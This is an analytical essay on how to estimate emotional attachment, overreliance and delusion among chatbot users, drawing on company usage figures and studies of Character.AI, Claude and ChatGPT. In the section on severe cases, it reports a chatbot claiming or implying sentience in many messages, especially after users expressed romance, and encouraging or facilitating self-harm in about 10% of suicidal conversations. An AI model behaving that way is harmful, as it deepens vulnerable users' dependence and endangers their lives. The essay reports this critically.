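A chatbot with 10 million weekly users might have 100 million conversations a week. If 0.3% of them showed at least moderate attachment, which is close to the rate for Claude, 300,000 conversations would be flagged each week. The number of people involved would depend on how many of those conversations came from the same users.

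| Flagged conversations per affected person, per week | People affected | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 30,000 | 0.3% |
| 30 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

A figure of 0.3% of conversations could reflect a mild problem that affects 3% of users or a consuming one that affects 0.1%. The share of users affected equals the share of conversations flagged only if affected users have, on average, as many flagged conversations as the average user has conversations of any kind.

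Anthropic's appendix reports that each user contributed no more than 1.15 conversations, on average, to any category of emotional conversation in its sample. This shows that a few people didn't dominate the sample, but individual users could still have had many emotional conversations that weren't sampled. Suppose that researchers sample 1% of all conversations, and that everyone who seeks companionship has 20 such conversations. Most of these people wouldn't appear in the sample, and those who did would contribute 1.1 companionship conversations each on average, almost the same as if they had sought companionship only once. Anthropic notes that heavy users may still exist.

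A rate per weekly user avoids this problem within a week. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, and 0.15% of that is 1.2 million people a week. But the weekly rate doesn't show how many different people are affected over a year. If the same people show heightened attachment every week, the total for the year is still 1.2 million. If they are different people each week, it is 52 × 1.2 million, or about 62 million. The true total must lie between the two, and where it lies matters a great deal because a bad week after a break-up is very different from a year of dependence.

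As a rough estimate, OpenAI's two rates suggest that most of these people's messages show no sign of heightened attachment. If all the flagged messages came from the flagged users, and those users sent as many messages as the average user, 20% of their messages (0.03 ÷ 0.15) would be flagged. If they sent five times as many, the share would be 4%.

### Companionship on Character.AI

Company records contain little about users' lives. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Of these, 237 also donated chats containing 464,687 messages in total. An earlier version of the study was titled *The Rise of AI Companions*.

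Estimates of how many people used the app for companionship vary with the measure. Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship when asked for their one main reason for using chatbots. But 51% described their favourite chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner", and 92.9% of those who donated conversations shared at least one that a model classed as companionship. Some of these conversations were romantic or sexual role-play, which people may enjoy as fiction.

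People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users, by 0.48 on the study's measure (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). This is about the same as the difference between single people and those in relationships (0.47). Among people who donated their chats, those whose chats contained a larger share of companionship also had lower well-being. People who used chatbots more intensively, for any purpose, tended to report higher well-being, but the donated chats did not confirm this. The amount of use alone is therefore a poor indicator of low well-being.

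The pattern was similar for disclosure. For each extra unit of willingness to disclose, well-being was 0.30 lower among people who mainly wanted companionship and about 0.08 higher among everyone else. This difference was significant when Zhang and colleagues classified people by their stated main use, but not when they classified them by how they described their favourite chatbot.

These correlations may reflect who seeks companionship from a chatbot more than what it does to them. People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and more willing to disclose to them. The conversations in which people disclosed the most often concerned emotional distress (60.8%) or suicidal thoughts (18%), and people in that state already have low well-being when they start chatting. The well-being score also included loneliness, social support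 and belonging, so someone who turned to a chatbot because they were lonely would score low almost by definition.

In the survey of older people in Guangzhou, those who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' study, but the survey compared users with non-users, whereas everyone in that study used chatbots.

The donors may also be unrepresentative. They got an extra $20, had to install a browser extension and chose which conversations to share. People who readily confide in a chatbot may be more willing to show researchers their chats, while others may have held back their most embarrassing ones. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for who donates, but it can't recover the conversations that donors left out.

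### Signs of dependence in companion chats

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for signs of "emotional overreliance" in the donated chats of 110 adults who used Character.AI or Replika. They define it as reliance on a chatbot for support that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. This is close to emotional dependence and does not refer to following wrong answers. They distinguished this behaviour from harm, such as withdrawal from other people, so that they could test whether the two occurred together.

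Five people checked 114 transcripts for 14 behaviours, after the researchers removed 41 that were only role-play. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, but in 9.8% of users' messages. Signs of harm appeared in 10.5% of the transcripts.

The 63.2% can't be compared directly with the fractions of a percent for Claude and ChatGPT because they measure different things. A transcript in this study could cover months of someone's chats, and it counted if a single message showed one of the behaviours. If each user message had an independent 9.8% chance of showing one, 64% of transcripts with ten user messages would count. These people had also chosen companion apps. Nguyen and colleagues describe the behaviours as relevant to overreliance, not as proof of it.

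Seventy-two transcripts contained one of the behaviours and 12 contained signs of harm, so at least 60 of the 72 showed no signs of harm. Nguyen and colleagues reasonably conclude that a single behaviour means little, and that companies should respond to patterns that recur and build on one another. But with only 12 cases, they couldn't establish which patterns predict harm. The count would also miss any harm that users never mentioned to the chatbot.

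### Severe cases and court claims

The most direct evidence on belief that a chatbot has a mind comes from people who say a chatbot harmed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 such people, many of them from a support group. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

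This analysis, unlike most analyses of usage records, coded talk of sentience. The chatbot claimed or implied that it had feelings or was conscious in 21.2% of its messages. All 19 users wrote messages that treated it as sentient, and all expressed romantic or friendly affection for it. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely as usual to claim or imply sentience within the next three messages. Conversations also tended to continue longer after such claims.

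This fits the prediction that seeing a mind in a chatbot leads to an unhealthy bond, but this sample can't be used to test it. The researchers left out logs that showed no signs of delusion, and they counted treating the chatbot as sentient as one such sign. Someone like Leila, who came to harm without believing anything odd about ChatGPT, would have been left out. This selection makes it unsurprising that everyone in the sample seemed to see a mind in the chatbot.

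There was also no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, and many such users might talk about sentience too. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' survey, 75% of people rated GPT-4o as conscious after chatting with it for a few minutes about everyday topics, and presumably few of them were in a delusional spiral. The percentages from the usage records are also approximate, because a model did most of the labelling and matched the human majority on 78% of a test sample.

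Other collections of cases have the same limitation. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers 185 first- and second-hand reports of harm, 102 of which involved delusions. Moore and colleagues also cite a review of psychiatrists' notes on many patients. The review found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role.

The mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14, brought the case *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. According to Nguyen and colleagues, she alleges that he had formed a strong attachment to a Character.AI persona, saw it as a romantic partner and withdrew from his life offline. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI with allegations that included dependency, delusions and suicide. These are one side's claims, and the lawyers making them have good reason to select the facts that help their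 case.

Cases like these can show that a kind of harm is possible, and sometimes how it unfolded, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many people used a chatbot in the same way without coming to harm. A tragedy that follows heavy use also doesn't prove that the use caused it. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people die by suicide each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Among 800 million users, that would be 80,000 deaths a year, and many of those people would have talked to a chatbot in their last weeks.

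OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people out of 800 million. This rate alone cannot show whether ChatGPT adds to the number. Researchers would also need to know how many of the same people would have had these symptoms without it.

The logs do show how the chatbot behaved, which can be judged without a comparison group. When Moore and colleagues' participants expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed them to help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. That is a serious fault in the product, regardless of what caused the user's distress or what the user believed about the chatbot.

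### What users believed

Most of these records can't show whether seeing a mind in a chatbot leads to dependence, because they code users' attachment but not whether users believe the chatbot has a mind. Where they do cover that belief, they mix it with other things. Sharma and colleagues' example of moderate attachment is a user who tells the AI, "you understand me better than anyone". That remark may also ascribe a mental state to Claude, so any link between attachment and belief in such data would partly result from how attachment was coded. They also describe a group of false beliefs that includes AI consciousness alongside surveillance plots and dead people who are secretly alive.

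An OpenAI study by Phang and colleagues came closer to testing whether people who see a mind in a chatbot are more attached to it. One of its classifiers flagged conversations in which users attributed human qualities to ChatGPT. The researchers also showed voice users a short pop-up survey, and they could match the answers of about 400 people to the labels on their conversations. People who considered ChatGPT a friend attributed human qualities to it in more of their conversations, and also expressed more affection and sought more support. But considering ChatGPT a friend isn't the same as thinking it has a mind, and the matched data can't show whether the sense of friendship came before or after these behaviors.

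Talk about consciousness is also an unreliable sign that a user sees a mind in the chatbot. Heavy users' chats sometimes included it, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. But a sceptic might raise the subject to tease the chatbot, and someone who assumes that it cares about them may never mention it.

OpenAI's survey shows that a company could collect the missing information without anyone reading a conversation. The company could ask a random sample of new users, including light ones, how far they think ChatGPT can reason and how far it can feel, then check whether those who gave higher ratings were more likely to show signs of dependence over the following year. It should also ask about loneliness, which could lead people both to give higher ratings and to become dependent.
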